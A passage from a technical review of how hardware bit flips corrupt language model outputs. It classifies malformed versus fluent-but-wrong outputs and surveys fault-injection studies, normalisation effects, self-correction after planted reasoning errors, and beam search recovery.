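The table applies the ordered test to seven awkward outputs, using the definitions above and no other rules.

| Output | Result of the test | Is another rule necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that parses but computes something else | Semantic corruption | No |
| A changed detail that the question did not ask about | Semantic corruption | No |
| A fluent answer in the wrong language | Same in meaning | Yes, about the required language |
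| A translation with one foreign word | Unclear | Yes, about foreign words |
| A correct sentence repeated forty times | Same in meaning | Yes, about repetition |
| A text cut off mid-argument | Depends on where it stops | Yes, about length limits |
| A changed tone | Same in meaning | Yes, about tone |

The definition also covers details the user didn't ask for. Suppose someone asks when the last ferry leaves. The fault-free answer is "9 pm, from Pier 2" and the faulted answer is "9 pm, from Pier 3". One can be true while the other is false, so the meaning differs. The user asked only for the time but will probably go to the pier in the answer. Changing another unrequested detail, such as the colour of the ferry, may do no harm, but it still changes the meaning.

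If the faulted answer is "Die letzte Fähre fährt um 21 Uhr", the test classifies it as a harmless rewording because it is good German and means the same as the English sentence. But the answer is useless to someone who reads no German. The simplest remedy is to treat the required language as part of the form. In a translation task, the prompt names that language. In other tasks, the language of the fault-free output can serve as the standard.

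An output with a single foreign word is harder to classify. *RetryTrigger* (Jiao and Yu, 2026), which presents a system that reruns a calculation when it suspects a fault, gives the example of a model that translates "What is your name?" as "Qu' est emergency votre nom?" The paper describes such outputs as semantically wrong but syntactically plausible. This example is hard to accept as syntactically plausible, because French grammar has no place for an English noun in the middle of this question. The sentence would be faulty even without "emergency", because the usual French is "Quel est votre nom?"

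But a rule against all foreign words would be too strict, because French writers use "week-end" and "marketing" every day and leave names as they are. A workable rule is to call a foreign word malformed unless it is a name, an established loanword or a word that also appears in the fault-free output. Under that rule Jiao and Yu's example is syntactic corruption, contrary to their own description. Their other example, an English definition of deep learning that ends "specialized in ? royal engineering performance", combines a stray question mark with a phrase that is grammatical but meaningless. A strict evaluator would call it malformed because of the question mark, while a lenient one would overlook the mark and call it semantic corruption.

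Each copy of the repeated sentence is correct, and forty copies mean the same as one. The defect is visible only in the text as a whole, so the form check has to cover more than single sentences. In the extreme case, which Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, the model writes a single token over and over until it reaches its length limit. That output is clearly malformed. For whole sentences, one could limit immediate repetition and allow more if the fault-free output also repeats itself, as a song with a refrain does. Two copies in a row might be a small blemish and forty are clearly a breakdown, but any limit set between them is arbitrary.

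A text that stops in the middle of a sentence is malformed. If it stops after a full sentence but before its conclusion, every sentence passes the form check, and the output is semantic corruption because the conclusion is missing. This distinction rarely arises for code, since a program that breaks off early usually has an unclosed bracket, which the parser will catch. A length limit can cut off any kind of text without a fault. If the experiment stops every answer at 500 tokens, for example, the fault-free output may also end mid-sentence. Researchers can separate these cases by recording whether each run ended with an end marker or at the limit.

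Changes in tone are hard to classify because the facts can stay the same. "We are sorry that we cannot offer you the position" and "You didn't get the job" have the same meaning under the definition above, but a company that asked for a kind letter would not want to send the second. One option is to count a change of tone as semantic corruption only when the prompt specifies a tone. Another is to record tone separately, so that the definition of meaning doesn't have to include it.

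### Outputs with more than one defect

Because the test stops at the first failure, each output gets exactly one label and the shares of the three classes add up to 100%. The defects themselves can occur together. The ferry notice shows the four combinations, if the fault-free output is "The last ferry leaves at 9 pm":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The final ferry leaves at 9 pm. | The last ferry leaves at 10 pm. |
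| Malformed | The last ferry leave at 9 pm. | The last ferry leave at 10 pm. |

The ordered test labels both sentences in the bottom row syntactic corruption, and a page of exclamation marks would get the same label. One sentence contains a small grammatical mistake. The other could make a passenger miss their boat, and the passenger may well trust it despite the grammar.

Checking form first still has a practical advantage. UBC points out that semantically incorrect outputs are harder to detect and remove than syntactically incorrect ones. If a program can discard malformed output automatically, the meaning of that output no longer matters, so checking form first gives the useful answer. This works well for code and tool calls but less well for prose, where a grammatical error seldom stops anyone from using the text.

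For prose, it would be better to record form and meaning separately. Evaluators would have to make two judgements about every text, and they would need an extra label for outputs too garbled to have a meaning. But they would then count the wrong time in the ferry notice as a change in meaning even if the verb was also wrong.

Long outputs create a similar problem. Most outputs in the 2023 study were short, such as a label, a name or a sentence, so one class per output was usually enough. In Rubey and colleagues' experiments with smart-home commands, one model produced an average of 1,656 tokens per fault-free run. A text that long could contain a garbled line, a changed number and a dozen harmless rewordings. Assigning one class to the whole text would hide most of these differences, and under the ordered test a single garbled line would determine the class. Evaluators could instead classify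 each sentence or step, but then they would have to match the parts of two texts that may be organised differently.

### Meaning and the user's purpose

Many comparisons of meaning don't require any knowledge of the user. The 9 pm and 10 pm in the ferry notice are different times for every reader. But one comparison in UBC's short example depends on context. In the European Parliament, which has only one chamber, "l'Assemblée" and "le Parlement" can refer to the same body. In France, the Assemblée nationale is one of two chambers, and a sentence about the whole Parliament would include the Senate. The researchers labelled the two translations as equivalent, which is reasonable for a sentence without context, though a historian of the French Senate might disagree.

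The context here determines what the words refer to. The user's purpose is separate, and it matters when two texts differ in precision or completeness. "About 63,500 teachers" and "63,519 teachers" are different statements, since the first could be true while the second is false. The difference matters to someone checking a payroll but not to a newspaper reader. Likewise, a summary that leaves out a minor point has a different meaning under the strict definition, even if nobody would mind the omission.

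The strict definition of "same in meaning" lets evaluators label outputs without guessing what a user needs. Experimenters usually take their prompts from test sets, so there is no real user to consult. If evaluators called two texts the same whenever the difference would not matter to the user, those who imagined different users would give different labels. The strict definition puts many trivial changes in the same class as dangerous ones, but evaluators can separately judge how much each change matters for a stated purpose.

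Jiao and Yu did most of their labelling with a program that compared each faulted output with the fault-free one and marked any deviation as a reason to rerun the calculation. They then checked a subset by hand for "semantic coherence", partly to avoid overstating the corruption rate. The program's comparison doesn't depend on what the text is for, but a person who judges a deviation harmless has to assume some reader and some use, and should record that assumption with the label.

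## Kinds of malformed and fluent but wrong output, and how often each occurs

Two later studies sorted the corrupted outputs of larger models and examined how common each kind was. Sun and colleagues divided wrong answers to mathematics problems into distorted and subtly wrong ones. Wen and colleagues sorted mathematics and code outputs into token corruption, language drift, logical corruption and premature termination. Most of these kinds fit the three classes, but some need an extra rule about language, repetition or length.

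| Scheme | Category | What it contains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Distorted | Repeated or meaningless tokens | Syntactic corruption |
| Sun and colleagues | Subtly wrong | A readable answer with incorrect information | Semantic corruption, if the fault-free answer was different |
| Wen and colleagues | Token corruption | Nonsensical or malformed tokens | Syntactic corruption |
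| Wen and colleagues | Language drift | Grammatical text that often mixes languages | Syntactic corruption, if the required language is part of the form |
| Wen and colleagues | Logical corruption | Coherent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops | Semantic corruption, except that loops may count as malformed |
| Wen and colleagues | Premature termination | Text that ends before the reasoning is complete | Syntactic corruption if it stops mid-sentence, otherwise semantic |

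Neither scheme has a category for altered output with the same meaning, and Sun and colleagues' final-answer rule counts any altered text as masked if its answer is right.

Counting only changed answers can miss most of the altered texts. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) used 43 medical exam questions that an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly without faults, and confirmed that repeated runs without faults gave identical output. The experiment then flipped single bits in the running totals of the model's integer arithmetic. Flips in the lowest 24 bits had no effect. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 73 of 86 trials but the chosen answer in only 5, so at least 68 outputs gave the right answer with altered text. Some of these may be harmless rewordings, and others may give a wrong reason for the right answer.

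### Distorted and subtly wrong answers

The split between distorted and subtly wrong outputs comes from part of the 13 million fault injections by Sun and colleagues. In this part, two models with about 7 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3, solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The researchers ran each problem with 1,000 faults of each kind: one flipped bit in a computed value, two flipped bits in a computed value, or two flipped bits in a stored weight.

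Yang's talk about this research, *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, gives an example of both types. The model has to work out the total weight of a bag holding 25 chocolate bars of 40 g each and 80 candied apples of 20 g each. Without a fault, it correctly answers 2,600 g. In the subtly wrong output, it uses 5 bars instead of 25, does the remaining arithmetic correctly, and answers 1,800 g. The distorted output is a long row of exclamation marks.

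Under memory faults, 13.28% of outputs were distorted, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% under computation faults. These figures probably describe Qwen2.5 alone, because less than 0.1% of Falcon3's outputs were distorted under computation faults.

Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in every case except Qwen2.5 under memory faults. In that case accuracy fell by 13.09%, and distorted answers alone could account for the entire loss. Falcon3 produced fewer distorted answers under memory faults, and its accuracy fell by 9.36%.

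The faults almost certainly caused the distorted outputs, since a healthy model hardly ever fills a page with exclamation marks. Some of the subtly wrong answers, however, may be ordinary mistakes. Sun and colleagues call an answer corrupted if it differs from the reference answer, and they don't mention removing problems that the model gets wrong even without faults.

Some of the subtly wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes that the bit flips didn't cause. When a single bit was flipped in a computed value, subtly wrong answers followed flips at all 16 positions, including the lowest fraction bit, which changes a number by less than 1%. Such a small change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but ordinary mistakes would also appear after flips at every position. The top exponent bit accounted for the largest share of the wrong answers, so faults clearly caused some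 of them.

### Which bits produce nonsense

Distorted outputs came from far fewer bit positions. Single flips produced them only when they hit the top exponent bit (bit 14 of a 16-bit value). Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced them.

Sun and colleagues grouped their trials of faults in weights by the higher of the two flipped bits. All the distorted outputs came from trials listed under bit 14 or bit 15, which is the sign bit. The sign bit may not be the cause, since a trial that flips both bit 14 and bit 15 is listed under bit 15. Chai and colleagues found that sign flips in 32-bit registers altered the text far less often than flips of the top exponent bit.

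Two random flips among 16 bits include the top exponent bit in 2/16, or 12.5%, of trials, which is very close to the 13.28% of outputs that were distorted. This suggests that nearly every memory fault that hit this bit in Qwen2.5 distorted the output, and that the overall rate mostly reflects how often the random flips included that bit. Flipping only one bit of each weight might produce about half as much distortion in the same model.

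Computation faults behave differently. A single random bit flip hits the top exponent bit in 6.25% of trials, but at most 1.21% of outputs were distorted, so more than four-fifths of those hits must have had a milder effect or none.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, found a similar pattern when they compared faulted outputs with fault-free ones. They flipped single bits in the key-value cache of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 2,400 trials. In 60 trials without flips, every output matched the fault-free output, so they could attribute differences in the other trials to the flips. They defined collapse as incoherent or repetitive output that shares almost no word sequences with the fault-free output. About 72% of the collapses came from flips in the top exponent bit and the rest from the three bits below it, with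 none from sign or fraction bits.

Most of the other changes were easy to overlook. In one output, a flipped fraction bit changed a suggested label for a picture of an atom from "Helium" to "Oxygen" and left the sentence otherwise intact. Yamamoto and Matsuura call this silent divergence, a term that covers both changes of meaning and simple rewording.

### Why large errors produce nonsense

A flip in the top exponent bit can turn a small number into an enormous one, and the effect depends on what the model does with that number next. Between layers, models rescale the row of numbers that represents each token. In a common version called RMS normalisation, the model divides every number in the row by the row's root mean square (a learned scaling factor follows, which is left out here):

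$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

Real rows hold thousands of numbers, but four are enough to show the effect:

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1, −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.73, −1.46, 0.37, 1.10 |
| Small error | 1, −2, 0.504, 1.5 | 0.73, −1.46, 0.37, 1.10 |
| Large error | 1, −2, 1000, 1.5 | 0.002, −0.004, 2.000, 0.003 |

The small error disappears in the rounding. Rescaling shrinks the large error to 2, so it can't grow without limit, but it also shrinks the other three numbers, which carried the information about the text, almost to zero. Any row with the same huge value in third place would look nearly identical after rescaling, whatever the token was.

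A single faulty weight puts an extreme value in the same column of every token's row at every step. All the rows then resemble each other, so the model computes nearly the same scores each time and can repeat the same token for a page.

A bad activation damages one token's row in one pass. Even if that token comes out wrong, the model computes a new row for the next token and can still use the undamaged rows for the earlier text.

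Some faults produce not-a-number values, which may explain why the distorted output in Yang's example consists of exclamation marks. If every token's score is not-a-number, no score is highest, and widely used software returns the first entry in the vocabulary, which for Qwen2.5 is an exclamation mark.

A corrupted weight can affect tokens that the model generates without using it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a study of deliberate bit-flip attacks, reports that flipping one chosen exponent bit in one expert of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model reduced its accuracy to zero. The output was multilingual gibberish from the start, although the model didn't use the damaged expert for the first several tokens it wrote. It had used that expert while reading the prompt, so the errors probably reached the output through the key-value cache.

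### Why small errors produce fluent mistakes

A small error shifts the scores slightly, and greedy decoding picks a different token only if the shift closes the gap between the best token and another one. Models convert scores *z* to probabilities *p* in such a way that, for any two tokens *a* and *b*,

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

In the earlier near tie, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so their log probabilities differed by only 0.12. If the best token has 90% and the runner-up 5%, the gap is 2.9. An error would have to be 20.6 to promote a token with a probability of one in a billion over one with 90%.

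A small error can therefore promote only a token that was already likely. Such a token usually fits the grammar and the topic, and the text continues fluently from there. Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the meaning, but replacing one number or name with another may produce a convincing mistake.

The effect also depends on where the error occurs. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at most positions but dropped by up to 10% at two. They suggest that these two positions hold tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers in a calculation, rather than words like "the".

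### How a plus sign became a minus sign

Yang's slides give the full text of the example in which a changed sign led to a wrong answer. Raymond was born 6 years before Samantha and had a son at 23. Samantha is now 31, and the question is how many years ago the son was born.

| Step | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Samantha is 31. | Samantha is 31. |
| 2 | Raymond is 6 years older, so he is 31 + 6 = 37. | Raymond was born 6 years before her, so he is 31 − 6 = 25. |
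| 3 | Subtract 23 from Raymond's age. | Subtract 23 from Raymond's age. |
| 4 | 37 − 23 = 14 | 25 − 23 = 2 |

Both subtractions in the faulted version are calculated correctly, and the only mistake is the minus sign in step 2. A careful reader could still find it without the fault-free text, because someone born before Samantha can't be younger than she is.

Sun and colleagues describe the fault as changing the plus sign to a minus, but the two texts diverge earlier in the sentence. "Is 6 years older than Samantha" became "was born 6 years before Samantha", which means the same thing. Perhaps the fault caused only this rewording, and the word "before" then made a subtraction more likely. The example doesn't settle whether that happened. Still, classifying the first changed token alone would be risky, because here that token begins a harmless paraphrase even though the answer is wrong.

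### Four categories at rising error rates

Wen and colleagues studied what happens as the bit error rate in a model's weights rises. They tested three DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights, on AIME 2024, the 30 competition mathematics problems mentioned earlier. They also tested models from the DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama families, with about 1 to 8 billion weights, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automated tests.

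In mathematics, logical corruption dominated at the lowest error rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. In code, logical corruption dominated at error rates up to 10⁻⁹. Above that rate, token corruption abruptly rose to 100% of corrupted outputs.

The researchers attribute the sharper change in code to its strict rules, under which a small disturbance can make a whole program unusable. That explains why a damaged program fails its tests, but not why its text turns into meaningless tokens, since a program with a missing bracket is unusable but still readable.

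The categories may partly explain the difference. Code offers less room for language drift, and a program that stops early usually won't parse, so an evaluator might count it as token corruption. Two of the four categories would then hardly appear, and the change would look more sudden. The study also used different models for the two tasks, which may also contribute to the difference.

Wen and colleagues also injected errors into one part of the model at a time. Faults in the attention and MLP layers, which do most of the computation, quickly moved the outputs from logical to token corruption at rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. The output layer, which computes the scores for the next token, deteriorated more gradually. The embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token, tolerated the highest error rates.

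Size explains some of this, because at a given bit error rate, a part with more weights receives more flips. The MLP layers typically hold over 60% of the weights. Chai and colleagues instead looked only at runs in which a part's output had already gone wrong, and found that the output layer was the most vulnerable. The embedding table is also less exposed because the model reads only the rows for tokens that occur in the text. If a text uses 1,000 different tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, flips in more than 99% of the table don't affect this lookup.

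### How many bits flip in a run

At the lowest error rates in the study, as the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-weight model showed, many runs would contain no fault. If a model has *N* weights of *b* bits each and every bit flips independently with probability *r*, the expected number of flips and the chance of having none are

$$\lambda = N b r, \qquad P(\text{no flip}) = (1-r)^{Nb} \approx e^{-\lambda}$$

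For 7 billion 16-bit weights and a rate of 10⁻¹², λ is 7 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁻¹², or about 0.11. The table also gives figures for the top exponent bit. Each weight has one such bit, so the expected number of hits on these bits is *Nr*, whether the weights have 16 or 32 bits.

| Bit error rate | Expected flips | Runs with no flip | Expected flips of a top exponent bit | Runs with at least one of these |
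|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.11 | 89% | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 | 33% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 | Almost none | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 112 | Almost none | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,120 | Almost none | 70 | Almost all |

The last column fits the rise in token corruption quite well. If one flip of a top exponent bit is usually enough to produce nonsense, as it seems to be in Qwen2.5, nonsense should become common around 10⁻¹⁰ and dominate by 10⁻⁹. For code, Wen and colleagues saw the collapse just above 10⁻⁹.

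Several of the code models are smaller, which could explain the delay. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, a model with 1 billion weights has a 37% chance of no flip in the top exponent bit of any weight. The number format, which the study doesn't state, could also matter, because flipping that bit has a less extreme effect in FP16.

### Ordinary mistakes among the logical corruptions

The calculation supports the result much less at low flip rates. At a rate of 10⁻¹², about nine in ten runs of a 7-billion-weight model contain no flips, as do about 39 in 40 runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model. If the researchers drew one set of flips for each of their ten trials, there is a one-in-three chance that the larger model had no flips in any of them.

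Runs without faults still produce wrong answers, because competition mathematics is hard for models of this size. Suppose a model solves half the problems when there are no faults, and 89% of its runs contain no flip. Even if every run with a flip gave a wrong answer, about 80% of all wrong answers would come from runs without one. Small reasoning models also typically produce contradictions, wrong derivations and loops when they fail to solve a problem, even without a fault.

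This may affect the published figures, depending on how Wen and colleagues labeled the outputs. They don't say who or what sorted the outputs, how they resolved doubtful cases, or whether they compared each output with a fault-free one. If they removed every output that matched its fault-free copy, the problem largely disappears, but if they sorted all the wrong answers, most of the logical corruption at 10⁻¹² was probably ordinary error. Their finding that small numbers of faults mainly disrupt reasoning is plausible, since other studies found fluent mistakes after single faults, but these data can't establish it.

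The researchers could settle the question by running the same prompts at an error rate of zero, sorting the wrong answers into the same four categories and reporting the shares beside those from the runs with errors. Language drift needs the same control. Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, the two main languages of its training text, during their fault experiments. Without the rate for runs without faults, nobody can tell how much of the switching the faults caused.

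The result for high error rates doesn't depend on these details, because flips are common at those rates and healthy models rarely write strings of meaningless tokens. The only remaining doubt is about the border with other categories. For example, the multilingual gibberish from the damaged expert could count as token corruption or as language drift.

### Changed numbers and omitted warnings

Both schemes put very different mistakes in the same category. The model copied a number wrongly in the problem about the bag of sweets and chose the wrong operation in the problem about Raymond. Sun and colleagues would call both answers subtly wrong, and Wen and colleagues would probably call both logical corruption.

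The categories are even less helpful for advice. Suppose the fault-free output is "Do not drink alcohol with this medicine. Take two tablets a day." Here are two ways in which a fault might change it:

- "Do not drink alcohol with this medicine. Take four tablets a day."
- "Take two tablets a day."

The changed dose is incorrect information, so it counts as subtly wrong. The text without the warning contains no false statement or flawed reasoning, and it isn't an obvious case of premature termination, because the missing sentence was at the beginning and the text ends normally. An evaluator would have to stretch one of the categories to include it. The three-class scheme correctly classifies both outputs as semantic corruption but doesn't distinguish them.

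The two mistakes call for different checks. A pharmacist can compare the dose with the packet, but a reader can't tell from the shortened text that a warning is missing. To distinguish the two, evaluators could list each piece of information in the fault-free output, record whether it is unchanged, altered or missing in the faulted output, and note anything the faulted output adds. Neither study reports how often faults remove information. Mathematics and programming tests are poorly suited to measuring this, because a solution that omits an explanation or caution still passes if its final answer is right.

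## When a fault does no harm

Under the final-answer rule, a fault counts as masked whenever the answer is right, so the label "masked" covers several different outcomes. Suppose the problem is "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left?" and the fault-free output is "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens. Giving away 5 leaves 7." The table lists four senses in which a fault could be harmless here and the evidence needed to establish each.

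| Sense of harmless | Output with the fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No token changed | 3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens. Giving away 5 leaves 7. | A clean run that repeats exactly |
| New wording, same meaning | Three boxes of 4 pens are 12 pens. After she gives away 5, 7 remain. | The fault-free text and a judgement that both texts mean the same |
| Different route to the same answer | Giving away 5 pens uses up one box and 1 pen from the next. That leaves 3 + 4 = 7. | A correct answer to compare with and a check of every step |
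| Error later repaired | 3 boxes of 4 pens make 14 pens. No, 3 × 4 is 12. Giving away 5 leaves 7. | The full text, including the wrong step and its correction |

The final-answer rule would also accept "3 boxes of 4 pens make 14 pens. Giving away 5 leaves 7." The answer is right, but the working contains a false statement. The error does no harm to someone who reads only the answer, but it could mislead a pupil learning the method.

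If a model with a damaged weight produces the same tokens as it would without the fault, the fault did not affect that answer, but it may still corrupt the answer to another prompt.

### Repaired or ignored

It can be hard to tell whether a model repaired an error or ignored it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its written working, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Because they planted the errors in the text and left the model itself undamaged, the errors are more like a computation fault, which can change a token and then disappear, than a faulty weight.

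A model's continuations after a planted error fall into three groups. In a silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. In a self-correction, it points out the error and then reaches the right answer. In error propagation, it follows the wrong step to a wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model bypassed the error in 94.5% of cases, openly corrected it in 1.6% and gave a wrong answer in 3.9%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% of the answers were wrong.

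Another language model did most of the labelling. When Jia and Mu gave it four versions of the instructions, the share of right answers it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them and never disagreed about which ones were error propagation. People can therefore separate repairs from bypasses fairly consistently, but an automatic count of repairs may depend mostly on the wording of the instructions.

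Larger models seem to recover from planted errors more often. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning steps reduced accuracy by 58% and 56% in two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, but by only 3% in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports an average drop of 78.1 percentage points for models under 30 billion weights and 41.7 for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1, whose drop was much smaller. Most fault-injection studies use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so they may underestimate how often larger models recover.

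A model can still fail to solve a problem after its mistake is found. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four fairly small models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they had the location of their error.

Sun and colleagues found no link between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. However, they compared the models on multiple-choice tests, where a model writes no working and so has nothing to repair.

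### How the network absorbs errors

Many harmless faults never reach the text because the rest of the model absorbs them. Chai and colleagues measured how often a deviation in one part of a model led to a wrong final output. This happened about 3% to 6% of the time for attention and MLP layers and generally less than 2% of the time for normalisation layers, but more than 18% of the time for the output layer of the smallest Qwen3 model.

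One way a network absorbs errors is through its activation functions, which bend the numbers between matrix multiplications. Many current models use SiLU:

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This function brings large negative numbers close to zero. It turns −8 into −0.003 and −800 into practically 0, so an error that changes −8 to −800 has almost no effect on the output. But it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so an error that changes 8 to 800 passes through in full.

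Residual connections also help limit the harm from a fault. Each block adds its result to the numbers it received, so information from earlier blocks can continue past a damaged one.

Huang and colleagues studied where in the network this protection is strongest. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights (Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek model and Gemma) on seven reasoning tests, two multilingual tests, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. In the main experiment they flipped one bit per trial and ran ten trials per question for each kind of fault and each stage of generation. Averaged over the three models, the largest drops in accuracy were 4.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 5.0 points on the HumanEval programming problems. Both drops came from faults that occurred while the model was producing the first token.

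The researchers then put computation faults into one block at a time, keeping the bit and the position within the block the same. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi's accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 of its 32 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in the last three. Across the three models, accuracy fell consistently when the faults were in the last three or four blocks. The researchers conclude that later blocks correct errors from earlier ones, while an error near the end has too few blocks left to correct it.

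The later blocks removed only part of the damage, though. Phi's accuracy was 85.20% without faults. It fell by 3 to 4 points when faults were in the early and middle blocks, and by about 5 points when they were in the last three.

Other studies found early layers more vulnerable. In the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model that Chai and colleagues tested, the first layer had an error rate of nearly 30%, far above the middle and later layers. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, also found earlier layers more vulnerable in two other models. They injected errors while the model was reading the whole prompt, when an early error can spread to many tokens and to the cache entries of every later block. Huang and colleagues injected theirs while the model was processing only the last token of the prompt. This difference in timing may explain part of the disagreement.

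The effect of a fault also depends on the type of layer. When Huang and colleagues compared the layers within Phi's last block, faults in the down-projection reduced accuracy on BoolQ the most, from 84.00% to 76.78%. This layer compresses a long row of numbers back to the model's usual length, and they think the compression concentrates the error. *ReaLM* also identifies the down-projection as sensitive, along with the layer that produces the output of attention, but attributes this to the normalisation that follows both layers, where one large error can distort the scale of the whole row. This explanation seems more convincing because compression can't explain why the attention output layer is sensitive, as that layer usually doesn't shorten the row.

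Normalisation can therefore remove an error, as in the example from Sun and colleagues, or spread it. Which of these happens depends on the size of the error, as the rescaling example in the previous section shows.

### Why a computation fault can end with the current token

A computation fault can affect later text only through the chosen token or the new entries in the key-value cache. If both are the same as in the clean run, the rest of the text is identical.

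An early fault can leave the current token unchanged and still affect a later one by corrupting the cache. Each block calculates its cache entries from the previous block's output, so if a fault strikes the MLP layers of block 10 in a 32-block model, the token's entries in the next 22 blocks may be wrong. Late faults are more likely to change the current token. But if a fault in the last block's MLP layers doesn't change it, later tokens are unaffected, because the current token's cache entries have all been calculated already.

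Wrong cache entries often do little damage. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache, accuracy on ARC fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, less than with faults in the weights. But the effect varied sharply between blocks when they put faults in the cache of one block at a time. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in block 8 and 73.33% with faults in block 9. The researchers suspect that some blocks hold more of the information that later tokens depend on.

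Some faults are harmless because they come too late. In the multiple-choice tests, a fault after the first token can't change the score. In the programming tests, the model could write up to 512 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that some faults may have landed in irrelevant positions when the solution was much shorter. Such trials raise the share of harmless faults but are not evidence that the model can tolerate errors.

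The model was less likely to recover when the fault came early in a long answer. Huang and colleagues tested faults between the 2nd and 64th tokens and suggest that early tokens often set the direction of the reasoning, while later ones refine it. Jia and Mu saw a similar pattern with planted errors, which led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when they came a quarter of the way through the working and 22.5% of the time when they came three-quarters of the way through.

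### Different experts, same words

In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault can change which parts of the network, or experts, the model uses without changing the text. In the translation experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, 78.6% of the gate-layer faults changed the selection of experts, and 47.4% of those changed a token. In the other runs where the selection changed, about 41% of the total, the model wrote an identical translation.

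A fault can also be harmless when it affects an expert that the model isn't using. Huang and colleagues tested a 41.9-billion-weight Phi model, which used only 20% to 30% of its experts on ARC and BoolQ. Memory faults during prompt processing reduced its accuracy on ARC by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 points for the smaller Phi model without experts.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice tests, where their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary model. It was less vulnerable in translation and question answering. They explain that a damaged expert directly affects about a quarter of the prompt's tokens, and the error then spreads to the other tokens and changes which experts are chosen later. A multiple-choice answer depends entirely on that single pass over the prompt, whereas many later tokens in a longer text don't use the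 damaged expert. The two teams used different models and number formats, so their results don't settle whether using experts makes models less vulnerable in general.

### Recovery by beam search and written working

Greedy decoding commits to one token at each step. Beam search instead keeps several candidate texts and compares their total probabilities, which gives the model a chance to abandon a wrong token. Suppose a fault raises the probability of a nonsensical word to 0.90 and leaves the right word with 0.08. The fault is gone in the next pass, and the model finds few good ways to continue after the nonsensical word:

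| Word chosen during the fault | Its probability | Best next word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Right | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |

Greedy decoding would already have chosen the nonsensical word. Beam search now prefers the right one.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on translation and summarisation, flipping two bits in a computed value. Beam search with six candidates was more resilient for the two models fine-tuned for these tasks. For the general-purpose models, the differences were not statistically significant. Two candidates were enough to get the benefit, and adding more increased the running time without a clear gain.

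Beam search should help less against fluent mistakes. If a fault changes "9 pm" to "10 pm", the words that follow are about equally likely after either time, so the candidate with the wrong time can still score highest. A faulty weight is also harder to avoid because it affects every candidate at every step. The researchers did not include such memory faults in this comparison.

Written-out reasoning gives a model another chance to recover. Sun and colleagues tested two models on GSM8K problems, first with their usual written reasoning and then with instructions to give only the final number. With reasoning, computation faults barely changed accuracy. Memory faults reduced it to about 90% of its fault-free level, which was still better than without reasoning. The researchers attribute this to models recovering from wrong tokens before they reach the answer.

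The test somewhat favours written working, because the computation faults occurred only during the reasoning and never during the final answer. When the model answered without working, every fault occurred while it was producing the answer. The scores also don't show whether a right answer followed unchanged working, a harmless rewording, a different method or a repaired mistake.

### How much corruption is tolerable

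Engineers who work with images and sound have long accepted small errors. *LLFI* (Thomas and Pattabiraman, 2013) distinguishes egregious data corruption, which makes an output unacceptable, from smaller changes that a user would tolerate. Pattabiraman later co-wrote the 2023 study that sorted language model outputs into three classes.

For images and video, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For ordinary 8-bit images, it is

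$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

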